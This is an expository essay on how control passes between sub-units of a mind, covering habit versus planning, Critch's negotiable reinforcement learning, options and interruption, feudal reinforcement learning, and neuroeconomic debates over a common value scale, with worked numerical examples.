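Neuroscientists have studied a related division of control between habit and planning. A habit system, called *model-free* in reinforcement learning, stores a value for each action and adjusts it by trial and error. A planning system, called *model-based*, learns what each action leads to and calculates values by looking ahead. Suppose a mouse has learned to press a lever for food, and the food then makes it ill. The planning system can lower the value of pressing the lever at once, but the habit system will keep that value high until pressing has led to enough bad results.

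*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain gives control to whichever system, planning or habit, is less uncertain about its value estimates. Planning makes better use of limited experience, while habit requires much less computation.

Practice could shift control from planning to habit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that after n presses of the lever, the habit system's estimate has a variance of 16/n and the planning system's has a variance of 4/n + 1. The extra 1 represents mistakes in looking ahead, which practice doesn't remove. After 4 presses the variances are 4 for habit and 2 for planning, so planning controls the mouse. They are equal after 12 presses, and from then on habit is in control. Relying on habit saves effort only if the brain can estimate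 these uncertainties with little computation. If it had to plan every action to find out how reliable planning was, it would save little.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, used brain scans to look for this kind of arbitration. They distinguished the planner from the habit learner by their prediction errors. The planner makes an error when an action leads somewhere unexpected, and the habit learner makes one when the reward is larger or smaller than expected. From these errors, they estimated how reliable each system was from moment to moment and looked for brain activity that tracked those estimates.

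They reported evidence that the brain divides control between the systems according to how reliable their predictions are. A review, *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, locates the reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, near the side of the front of the brain, and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front. A third region, lower down in the middle of the prefrontal cortex, seems to take a weighted average of the two systems' values.

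Later studies found similar signals. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019), activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex followed the reliability of both systems, but most closely that of whichever system was more reliable at the time. The two reliabilities had an average correlation below 0.3, so the researchers could tell them apart. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, people decided whether to rely on someone else's advice or on their own experience. The brain activity linked to that decision overlapped with the region Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty had found, which suggests the region is not specific to habit and planning.

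These results are correlations, and confidence could also explain them. People probably feel more confident when at least one system is predicting well, so a region that tracked confidence would also track the higher of the two reliabilities, even if it didn't influence which system was in control.

In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region higher up on the side of the brain, and found that people relied more on habit. Disrupting the left side impaired planning only in people with a low working memory capacity. These results show that the balance of control can shift, but not that the disruption affected an arbiter. It could have caused the same shift by impairing the planner, since *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal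 model-based and model-free learning* reports signals for the planner's own prediction errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

It is also unclear how separate the two systems are. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, reflected the predictions of both systems, in the same proportions as people's choices did. They had expected it to reflect only the habit system's errors. If both systems feed into one learning signal, "arbitration" may be better understood as the brain mixing two kinds of calculation than as a contest between two sub-units.

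### Five learners playing Atari

*An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) applies the same idea to a system that plays Atari games. The system contains five variants of DQN, a program that learns the values of actions with a neural network. Each variant gets a reliability score proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is its mean squared error and T is a constant. If T equals 2σ², this has the same form as MOSAIC's rule.

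The system averages these scores over time so that one bad prediction doesn't matter much. It also keeps them between a minimum and a maximum, so no variant loses all its influence. It then multiplies each variant's values by its score, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

Jang and Kim tested the system on 26 games, each lasting a million steps. Every 200,000 steps, they changed the goal, the chance that a random action would replace the intended one, or both. No variant was best under all conditions, but the full system did best in 15 of the 26 games, ahead of two established systems and a version of itself built from identical learners.

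Jang and Kim call arbitration the key to this success, but the system performed about as well when they replaced arbitration with random selection. They suggest that much of the benefit came from training, where the reliability scores also determined which variant learned from each experience. The scores did contain some information about ability. The variant that performed best when trained alone was among the system's two top-rated variants 51% of the time, compared with 41% with shuffled rankings.

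### Members who disagree about the facts

In MOSAIC, a module that predicts well gains influence over how the arm reaches a goal that all the modules share. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved that accurate predictions can also give a member of a group more influence over the goal itself. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people or countries that share an AI system but have different aims and different beliefs about the world. They want a policy that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Each judges policies by their own beliefs.

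Critch proves that any such policy starts with a weight for each member and then multiplies that weight by the probability the member gave to what the system has observed. At each step, the policy chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ is the first member's starting weight, and P₁ is the probability they gave to the observations so far, given the actions taken. E₁[U₁] is their expected utility under their own beliefs. The other terms are the same quantities for the second member.

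Suppose two members have weights of 0.5 each, and one gives rain a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.3. If it rains, their weights become 0.45 and 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If it stays dry, they become 0.05 and 0.35, a ratio of 1 to 7.

The members agree to this because it works like a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If they always split the cake, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

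Harsanyi's weighted sum cannot produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20, whatever the colour. The robot could use the colour to choose between Alice and Bob only if those two options tied for the highest score. They tie when r is ½, but each then scores 15, which is less than 20, so the robot splits the cake.

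*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) includes Harsanyi's formula as the special case in which the members agree on all probabilities. Each observation then multiplies their weights by the same number, so the ratios between the weights never change.

A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, as judged before anything happens. The proof treats those weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin flip, which decides whether Alice or Bob is right about both how the world works and which utility function to pursue. An agent that didn't know how the coin had landed would update its probabilities using Bayes' rule, and this produces exactly the changing weights in the theorem.

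The policy therefore maximises one utility function, but that function depends on an imaginary coin. Without the coin, no fixed weighting of what Alice and Bob want explains the robot's choices. We could write a utility function that assigns more value to Alice getting cake when the cake looks red, but neither of them cares about the colour, so the function would reflect the terms of their bet rather than anything either of them wants. The weights of the patient and impatient sub-agents also had to change for the mind to keep to its plan, but they depended only on time, whereas Alice's and Bob's weights depend on what happens.

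Critch suggests that people might sometimes work like this. Many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. If a person's mind contained several outlooks, each combining beliefs with aims, evidence for an outlook's beliefs would also strengthen its aims, and this might feel to the person like discovering what is right.

The theorem does not show that the bet is good for them. Alice and Bob both expect 27, but at least one of them is wrong. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get by splitting it. If Alice's forecast is correct, she averages 27 and Bob averages 3.

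Several of Critch's assumptions may also fail inside a mind. The members must know what policy they have chosen and what the others believe, and must still disagree after taking each other's views into account. Critch notes that members may have reason to misreport their beliefs. Critch and Russell add that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to keep it after its bets are settled. The weights can also become very unequal. After ten rainy days with the same forecasts, the ratio of 3 to 1 would grow to about 59,000 to 1. In the simpler version of MOSAIC, by contrast, a module's share depends on its latest error, so it can regain control as soon as its predictions improve.

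### Good predictions and good aims

Forecasting rain correctly doesn't show that a sub-agent's aims are better than another's. This doesn't matter in MOSAIC, where every module pursues the same desired state. Accuracy is also a sensible basis for choosing between habit and planning, because both estimate the return from each action. But when sub-agents have different aims, giving control to the most accurate one can put the wrong one in charge.

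A sub-unit can gain control by making the world easy to predict. Suppose an idle unit keeps an animal in its burrow, where the unit receives no reward and predicts none. An active unit can find food worth 1 at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it predicts a return of 10. While the animal stays in the burrow, the idle unit's value error is 0. The active unit receives no reward but still predicts 10 from the next step on, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. If σ is 1, Sugimoto and colleagues' rule gives the idle unit 62% of the control, even though the active unit would feed the animal.

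As in W-learning, the active unit's forecast is a problem because it assumes that the unit will be in control. Sugimoto and colleagues reduce this danger by making every controller choose the action that its value function rates highest, so no controller is built to favour idleness. This protects the animal only if the controllers have learned accurate values for the alternatives. A controller's value error is small when its expectations match what happened, even if it earns very little.

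A sub-agent might also predict failure and then cause it. Suppose a gloomy sub-agent gives a person a 90% chance of failing an interview and a hopeful one gives 30%. The gloomy one then persuades the person not to prepare, and they fail. If the mind scored the original forecasts, the gloomy sub-agent's weight would triple relative to the hopeful one's.

Critch's formula guards against this by using the probability of what happened given the actions taken. The hopeful sub-agent gave its 30% on the assumption that the person would prepare. If both sub-agents gave someone who didn't prepare a 90% chance of failing, the mind would multiply both weights by 0.9 and their ratio would stay the same. MOSAIC has a similar safeguard, because every predictor receives a copy of the command that the arm carried out. A module gains no advantage from an outcome that the other modules would also have predicted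 from that command.

The safeguard works only for actions that the other sub-units know about and understand. If the gloomy sub-agent also makes the person speak in a flat voice, and the hopeful one doesn't realise how much this puts interviewers off, the hopeful one will still lose weight when the interview goes badly.

It also can't correct forecasts that the mind never tests. A fearful sub-agent might predict that people at parties will be unkind and keep the person at home, where that forecast is never tested. Its predictions at home are as good as any other sub-agent's, so it loses no influence. The minimum weight in Jang and Kim's system would leave the other sub-agents some influence, but not necessarily enough to get the person to a party.

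## How can control pass between slow and fast sub-units?

A sub-unit that leads an animal to a distant river needs control for much longer than one that pulls the animal's paw off a thorn. If sub-units compete for control at every step, a slow one may lose control before its plan succeeds. If the slow sub-unit always keeps control until it has finished, the animal may miss something better or walk into danger.

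### Courses of action

In reinforcement learning, a course of action that lasts several steps can be represented as an *option*. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by the situations in which an agent may start it, the policy the agent then follows, and a rule for when it stops. For example, an agent can start an option for opening a door only where there is a door. The agent then follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single muscle twitch also counts as an option, so a mind can compare long and short courses of action directly.

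Suppose a mouse can either walk to a feeder that gives a reward of 10 on the fifth step, or graze where it is for a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 at the start, and five steps of grazing are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.10, so the mouse should walk. A unit that considered only the next step would graze, because the first step of the walk gives no reward.

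If the options differ in length or end in different situations, what happens afterwards also matters. In general, the value of an option that lasts k steps is the sum of the discounted rewards during those steps plus γᵏ times the value of the situation in which it ends.

A mind that uses options can behave differently in identical surroundings. A mouse may pass the same spot on its way to food one day and on its way to water the next, and turn a different way each time. Sutton and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the mouse chooses its options, and its actions within each option, based only on its present situation. To predict the mouse's next move, an observer would also need to know which option it is following. The hungry and thirsty mice in Richman and colleagues' study may have eaten and drunk in long runs because each choice of spout started an option lasting many mouthfuls.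 Such a mouse could still be maximising one reward, but only among the options it has.

### When to interrupt

After two steps towards the feeder, the rest of the walk is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Suppose the mouse can now get an immediate reward of 9 by giving up the feeder, and neither choice affects anything later. It should take the offer, since 9 is more than 8.1. After four steps the feeder is worth 10, so the mouse should turn down the same offer.

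Sutton and colleagues prove the *interruption theorem*. Suppose a mind knows what each option is worth if it always finishes the options it starts. Now suppose it starts interrupting an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing again by its usual policy. Its expected return will then be at least as high as before from every situation, and strictly higher from any situation that could lead to such an interruption.

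To see why, suppose the mind interrupts only the current option and then finishes every option it starts afterwards. It behaves as before until the interruption, when it exchanges a less valuable future for a more valuable one, so it cannot do worse on average. The same argument applies to every later option.

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simulated agent crossing an open space that contains seven landmarks. Each option leads straight to one landmark, and the agent can start it only within a certain distance of that landmark. If the agent has to reach each landmark before heading for the next, it needs at least 600 steps to reach its goal. When it can interrupt an option partway, it cuts the corners and needs 474. The shortest route takes 425 steps, but finding it means planning with tiny movements in every direction.

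An agent can even choose again at every step, and the options still help it calculate values. In another example, an agent had to plan a route through several rooms to a goal. With options for reaching the doorways, it had nearly correct values for every square after four rounds of calculation. Without them, it would have had values only for squares within three steps of the goal.

Sutton and colleagues describe interruption as an improvement that takes almost no extra work, but the values it needs are not always available. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, notes that a slow unit normally needs to know values only in the situations where a faster unit might finish. To interrupt at any moment, it needs them in every situation, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. The theorem also assumes a single value function,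 so it can't be used to work out when a mouse's thirst should interrupt its hunger unless the mouse already has a common scale for the two.

### Switching too often

Suppose food and water lie 10 steps from a mouse in opposite directions. Its hunger and thirst are so evenly matched that random fluctuations decide which is stronger at each step, and the mouse always moves towards whichever it needs more. On average it will take 10² = 100 steps to reach either one, although it could reach both in 30.

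One solution is to have the winning unit keep control for a minimum number of steps. The average falls to 50 steps if the unit keeps control for 2 steps at a time, to 20 for 5 steps, and to 10 for 10 steps. Shabadi and Mallik's auction for controlling a robot gave the highest bidder control for a fixed number of steps. The drawback is that a mouse committed to 10 steps will keep walking even if a predator appears on the second.

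The mouse would also dither less if its units took distance into account. Suppose food and water are each worth 10 on arrival and the discount factor is 0.9. After one step towards the food, continuing is worth 4.30 and turning back for the water is worth 3.49. After five steps, the values are 6.56 and 2.29. A random error would have to be larger than 0.8 to turn the mouse round after the first step, and larger than 4.2 after the fifth. So once the mouse has made some progress, it persists without any special rule.

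A mind can also require a rival's value to be higher by some margin before it switches. With a margin of 0.5, the mouse on its way to the feeder would still give up 8.1 for 9. With a margin of 1 it would refuse, and lose 0.9. If switching takes time or energy, the values should already account for that, and an extra margin is useful only as protection against errors in the values.

Persistence can also last too long, for example if the mouse keeps waiting for a broken feeder to open. Sutton and colleagues allow options to have time limits, which end them even if they have not reached their target. Such an option has to keep track of how long it has been running.

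### When every unit succeeds but the whole does worse

Even if control passes at the right moments, units that pursue separate goals may not produce the best overall result. Suppose a mouse is in one room and its food is in the next. The near door is 3 steps away, and the food is 9 steps beyond it. The far door is 5 steps away, and the food is 4 steps beyond that. A unit whose only task is to leave the room will take the near door, and the journey to the food will take 12 steps instead of 9.

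Dietterich distinguishes two standards a layered system can meet. It is *recursively optimal* if each unit does its own task as well as possible, given how the units below it behave. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the same division into tasks would earn the whole system more reward. The mouse that takes the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Dietterich says earlier researchers missed the difference because they studied tasks that could end in only one way, like leaving a room with a single door.

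The problem disappears if the unit for leaving the room also receives a penalty at each door equal to the number of steps from there to the food. The near door then scores −3 − 9 = −12 and the far door −5 − 4 = −9, so the unit chooses the far door. But someone has to supply those penalties, and they will be wrong if the food moves. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed penalties and corrects them until the system is hierarchically optimal. It has to solve the whole layered problem repeatedly, so it isn't always faster than solving the problem without layers.

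Recursive optimality lets a unit learn its task once and reuse what it learned on any journey, because the unit ignores what comes next. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer gives a unit information about the wider task only where it matters. For example, the unit for leaving the room could be given the mouse's destination. It would then choose the right door but have to learn a separate route for each destination.

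A badly chosen goal for a unit can trap a robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, and the unit for that room counts its task as complete if the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the unit takes the robot back into the left-hand room. The unit for the left-hand room then sends it out again, and the robot goes back and forth forever, even though both units complete their tasks every time.

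A layered mind can still have one value function, even if no single unit stores all of it. Dietterich demonstrates this with a simulated taxi that earns 20 for delivering a passenger and loses 1 for every action. When the taxi is one step from the passenger, the lowest unit stores −1 for that step. The unit for fetching the passenger stores −1 for the pickup that follows. The top unit stores 12, which is the 20 for the delivery minus 1 for each of the 8 actions it will take. The total, 10, is the whole system's expected return. Such a sum exists for any policy that fits the division into tasks, including a bad one such as leaving by the wrong door, so it doesn't show that the system is maximising anything.

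### Managers and workers

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton gave slow units complete authority over fast ones. They divided a maze of 32 by 32 squares into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each area at every level. A manager could order the level below to move to a neighbouring area or to search for the goal inside the present one. That level then kept control until the agent entered a different area on the manager's map. A manager's orders therefore lasted as long as necessary, with no fixed minimum.

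A worker earned its reward for obeying its manager, even if the order was a mistake. It earned nothing for disobeying, even if that helped the manager reach its own goal. This let the workers become good at moving between areas before the system had ever found the goal. Workers received orders without the reasons for them, and managers received information only about whether the workers had succeeded and how much effort it took, not about how they had carried out the orders.

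The feudal system was slower than an ordinary learner at first, because it wasted many moves on orders that were impossible or pointless. Later it learned the route to the goal much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location, but it could then explore efficiently because it had already learned how to get from one area to another. They caution that they had made little effort to tune either system.

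The feudal system also made some detours, such as going north at one square when south would have been better, because of how the researchers had divided the maze. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a worker with access to the orders its manager had received could sometimes take a shortcut. But if every worker had access to all the information, each would have to solve the whole problem, and there would be no point in having layers.

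They compare the system to a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who trained animals with rewards. Each worker is close to being a sub-agent because it has its own reward and can reach its target by several routes, but its aim changes with every new order.

Managers and workers can also disagree if they discount future rewards differently. Suppose a manager makes one choice every ten steps and multiplies later rewards by 0.9 per choice. That is a discount factor of about 0.99 per step, so the manager looks roughly ten times further ahead than a worker that multiplies by 0.9 per step. If both influenced the same decision, their mixed discounting could make the mind reverse its plans. To match the worker, the manager would have to multiply by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, per choice.

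### Who gets the credit for a reward?

Suppose a far-sighted unit starts the walk to the feeder and controls the mouse for four steps. A short-sighted unit that responds only to food within reach then takes over and eats. If the mind credits whichever unit is active when the reward arrives, the short-sighted unit gets all the credit for the reward of 10. After enough meals, the far-sighted unit may have too little influence to start the walk. The mouse would then stay where it is and graze, and its return over five steps would fall from 6.56 to 4.10.

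The rule for valuing options avoids this by crediting the far-sighted unit for the situation it hands over. When the short-sighted unit takes control, the mouse is about to receive a reward of 10, so the far-sighted unit's four steps were worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 at the start. This works only if the mind values that situation correctly. If it overestimates the value of standing next to a feeder, a unit could earn credit for leading the mouse to empty feeders, at least until the mind learned from finding no food there.

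In feudal learning, a worker receives its reward as soon as it reaches its target. The manager still has to learn from the distant reward, but it makes far fewer choices than the workers, so it has fewer to assign credit to.

Assigning credit is less of a problem if the sub-units judge the plans of a single planner instead of taking turns acting. A hunger unit could then object to a plan that would leave the mouse without food tomorrow, and its influence would not depend on whether it was in control when the food arrived.

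### Slow layers that set the context

In predictive accounts of the brain, a slow unit can influence behaviour without taking control away from a fast one. *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain* (Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston, 2008) proposes that higher layers of the brain represent things that change slowly, and that these representations determine how faster ones unfold. For example, what a speaker intends to say changes more slowly than the sounds of each word, and it limits which sounds are likely to come next.

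A simulation of birdsong demonstrated the idea. A fast system with a time constant of 0.25 seconds produced the changes in pitch and loudness. A slow system with a time constant of 2 seconds controlled a setting that determined whether the fast system settled down, repeated itself or behaved chaotically. The slow system therefore shaped the song without specifying every note. A simulated listener had to infer the state of both systems from the sound, although it could not hear the slow one directly.

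Kiebel and colleagues suggest that the same arrangement can guide action, because a slow prediction can come true by steering the fast ones. They describe the conflict between eating a chocolate cake and keeping to a strict diet as a conflict between timescales. But their simulation is about recognising a song, so it does not show how a brain would settle that conflict.

*Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) proposes that higher levels pass goals down to lower ones, while a parallel set of brain areas determines the precision of each goal according to the person's needs and circumstances. In the paper's example, someone in a restaurant is deciding whether to have dessert. Hunger makes the cake attractive, the belief that they are on a diet makes it less so, and remembering that it is their birthday can override the diet.

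Precision works here as it did in the lunchtime meeting, where the person stayed once the status unit's precision was high enough. On a birthday, the diet is still a goal, but its precision falls, so it has less influence on the choice.

Pezzulo and colleagues also simulated a game of patience. A player starts with a low offer, which might turn into a high one or disappear in any of 16 rounds. Suppose the offers are worth 5 and 10, and in each round the chance of an improvement is q and the chance of losing the offer is r. Waiting one more round has a higher expected payoff than accepting if 10q + 5(1 − q − r) > 5, which simplifies to q > r. In one simulation, the player waited and accepted the high offer at the tenth choice. In another, the offer disappeared at the fifth.

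The game shows that a player using active inference can hold back from an immediate reward. But Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that the game is not explicitly hierarchical, so it does not test whether slow goals guide fast ones as they propose.

Brain scans provide some evidence for layers with different speeds. *Augmenting Human Selves Through Artificial Agents* describes studies by Hasson and colleagues in which sensory areas responded to single words (about 1 second), other areas to sentences (about 8 seconds), and a third network to paragraphs (about 38 seconds). *Estimating fMRI timescale maps* also reports that activity changes more quickly in sensory areas than in areas involved in longer thought processes. These findings show that brain areas combine information over different periods, but not that the slower areas direct the faster ones.

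### A controller that learns when to switch

In most of these systems, a designer decides what the slow units can choose and when their choices end. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned both from examples. It started with a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones, as language models do. This model learned to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The agent moved around a 7 by 7 grid in one version, and in the other it was a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, with eight controllable joints.

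The examples did not include the experts' goals, but the model learned to represent them. In the grid version, a simple test of its internal activity identified the expert's current goal about 50% of the time from the middle layers onwards, compared with 30% in earlier layers. The researchers then trained a separate controller for each goal to alter activity in a middle layer. Switching these controllers on in the right order made the model complete longer sequences of goals than it had seen, with a high success rate. The later layers translated each goal into individual movements.

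Those controllers needed a person to label the goals. To remove that need, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the sequence model and added a network that produced its own controllers. At each step, the network proposes a new code for a controller, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the proposal to use:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × old code

If β is 0, the old controller stays active, and if β is 1, the new one replaces it. The network learned to improve the sequence model's predictions of the experts' actions, with a penalty for proposals that carried a lot of information. Although no rule required it to switch rarely, β stayed close to 0 most of the time and jumped to nearly 1 when the expert moved on to a new goal.

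The penalty may explain this. When β is 0, the proposal has no effect, so it can be random noise, which incurs no penalty. A useful proposal has to carry information, so the penalty in effect applies to each real switch but not to keeping an old controller.

Kobayashi and colleagues then gave the system harder tasks. The grid agent had to visit 12 squares in order after training on sequences of 6, and the ant had to visit 4 after training on 3. Each agent received a reward only after completing the whole sequence correctly. Sampling individual actions from the sequence model's predictions succeeded about once in a million attempts. The new system instead learned which controller to use next and chose again only when the switch opened.

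It reached a high success rate in both environments. The alternatives included ordinary reinforcement learning applied to the same sequence model and an earlier method for discovering options, and none of them learned the tasks within a million attempts.

Two of the failures show why the timing of switches matters. In one version, the researchers forced β to be 1 at every step. This version also succeeded fairly often at the start, but it could not build on its successes. An ant can take up to 500 steps to visit four squares, and if every step involves a new choice, it is hard to tell which choices earned the reward. In another version, the sequence model kept learning alongside the controller instead of staying frozen. For most strengths of the penalty, this version switched once at the beginning and never again.

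The learned controllers were unreliable. When the researchers inserted the code for a colour partway through the ant's journey, its success in reaching that colour rose only from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that the ant had never visited in that order, success rose from 10% to 24%. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that their tasks were small and controlled, and that larger models and more realistic tasks still need testing.

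The system also learned when experts finish a goal, which is different from learning when to abandon one. The experts rarely turned back partway, and the switch stopped learning before the system began to earn rewards. The experiment therefore does not show whether the system would leave a walk worth 8.1 for an offer of 9. Its controllers also did not compete over which reward to pursue, because they all served the same final reward.

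## Does the brain compute one value or many?

Several of the rules for passing control between sub-units require different needs, such as hunger and thirst, to be compared on a common scale. Neuroeconomics researchers have looked for such a scale in the brain. They estimate from people's choices how much they value each option, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with that value.

### A shared scale for unlike goods

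*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews brain-scanning studies in which activity in the same few areas reflected how much people valued money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. These areas were the striatum and two neighbouring regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the front of the brain) and the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes).

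Two goods can affect the same brain region without sharing a scale. If someone values a sandwich at $3, a region that uses a common scale should respond equally to the sandwich and to $3. But a region could respond to both sandwiches and money and still respond to this sandwich as it does to $1. Studies that measure exchange rates between goods are therefore more informative. In one such study, described in the same review, activity in part of this frontal region tracked the rate at which people traded money for the sight of attractive faces.

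Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, reasoned that because people can choose between different kinds of reward, the circuits that value them must converge somewhere. To map those circuits, they had people make risky choices after going without food and water. Their later review, *The root of all value* (2012), statistically combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis, which identified part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as the main area that represents value on a common scale.

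In *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018), people chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. Activity in the front part of the same region tracked the lottery's value in both cases. A program trained on brain activity from the visual trials could estimate value in the spoken trials, and vice versa. The signal therefore can't just be a response to particular pictures or sounds, though it could reflect something else that increases with value, such as attention.

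Experiments that interfere with these areas have given mixed results. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation as evidence that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of that area made no difference. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes similar conflicts among earlier studies and that other areas, including parts of the striatum and thalamus, also represent value. If several areas carry the same information, an animal might choose normally after losing one of them. A failed attempt to disrupt choice therefore doesn't show that the brain lacks a common scale.

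### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not compute economic value at all in many of these experiments. They define value as the worth of a single item, expressed as a number on a scale shared by all kinds of goods, that doesn't depend on what else is available. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to the reward from one outcome, not the expected return.

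They accept that brain activity correlates with value, but so do attention, surprise, planned movements and how vigorously an animal acts. Value is also hard to separate from preference, because researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with the inferred value.

Some neurons that seem to encode value change their response when the alternatives change. In an early study, Tremblay and Schultz found that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A signal for the reward's own worth should have stayed the same. The neurons might have been adjusting a common scale to fit their limited range of firing rates, and some later studies found more stable responses. But Hayden and Niv think it is simpler to assume the neurons reflect a preference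 the brain has already formed.

Neurons that only distinguish between options can look as though they encode value. In the orbitofrontal cortex, some neurons fire more for valuable options, some fire less, and most show no relationship with value. Suppose an experiment has three options and each neuron fires at a different rate for each one, in an order unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders, one rises with value and one falls, so a third of the neurons would seem to encode value.

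Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. Rich and Wallis showed monkeys pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, and could tell from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex which amount was on offer. If that activity encodes value, two 0.05 ml pictures shown together should produce the same pattern as one 0.10 ml picture, even if the monkey has never seen the pair before. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried this.

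The test works for amounts of one juice but would mislead for food and water. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model puts the rewards for eating and drinking on one scale, yet the reward for doing both is not the sum of the two.

An animal can also choose well without a common scale. Someone looking for a flat could compare rents first and consider size only if the rents were similar. Hayden and Niv also describe how a swarm of bees chooses a nest site. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and not accurately. Scouts that find a good enough site advertise it, and the sites compete for supporters. A site's support is loosely related to its quality, but no bee works out the site's overall value.

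Their main alternative is that the brain learns a policy directly. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and an actor learns which action to take. An action becomes more likely if the result is better than the critic predicted, and less likely if worse. If four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then chooses as well as possible, but its weights don't show that the second action gives more juice than the first, or that the last two are equally good.

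Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that fits this account. People learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair, although it sometimes brought a loss and the other sometimes brought a gain. A policy learner could make this mistake because it had learned to favour the better option in the losing pair and avoid the worse option in the winning pair.

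But learning a policy directly still requires a common scale of reward. If a mouse's critic learns from both food and water, the brain must turn them into a single number before the critic can calculate a prediction error. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning presupposes such a scale, although they don't think the rewards must be consistent in the way economists require. A mouse could therefore learn from a single combined reward without its brain comparing the worth of food and water when it chooses.

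They also accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* argues that these values play a larger role, because people routinely trade food, money, safety and leisure against one another. A clear value signal in one experiment would not show how often the brain relies on such signals elsewhere.

The brain could also store separate values for food and water and combine them only when it makes a choice. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose a model in which an animal learns one value for each type of reward, then weights those values by its current needs. Suppose a bush is worth 5 for food and 2 for water, and a stream is worth 1 for food and 6 for water. If hunger has twice the weight of thirst, the bush scores 12 and the stream 8. If thirst has twice the weight, the bush scores 9 and the stream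 13. The animal can change its choice as soon as it becomes thirsty, without learning anything new.

This model predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to errors about one type of reward than to errors about another. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and many neuroscientists think the neurons that release it signal prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues report that some of these neurons do respond more to one type of reward. If the model is right, the brain learns many values but combines them into a single value for each choice.

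### Money today or money later

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about patience. If someone's preferences reverse as a reward gets closer, their brain might contain a patient system and an impatient one, or it might compute a single value that falls hyperbolically with delay.

Samuel McClure and colleagues tested the first possibility in 2004. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* describes their experiment as the first neuroimaging study of choices between earlier and later rewards. They started from a formula that economists use for present bias, in which a reward worth u now is worth βδᵗu if it is delayed by t, where β and δ are both at most 1. The factor β reduces every delayed reward by the same proportion. If β is 0.8 and δ is almost 1, $11 tomorrow is worth about $8.80 today, so a person would rather have $10 today. But the same person prefers $11 in a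 year and a day to $10 in a year, because β applies to both.

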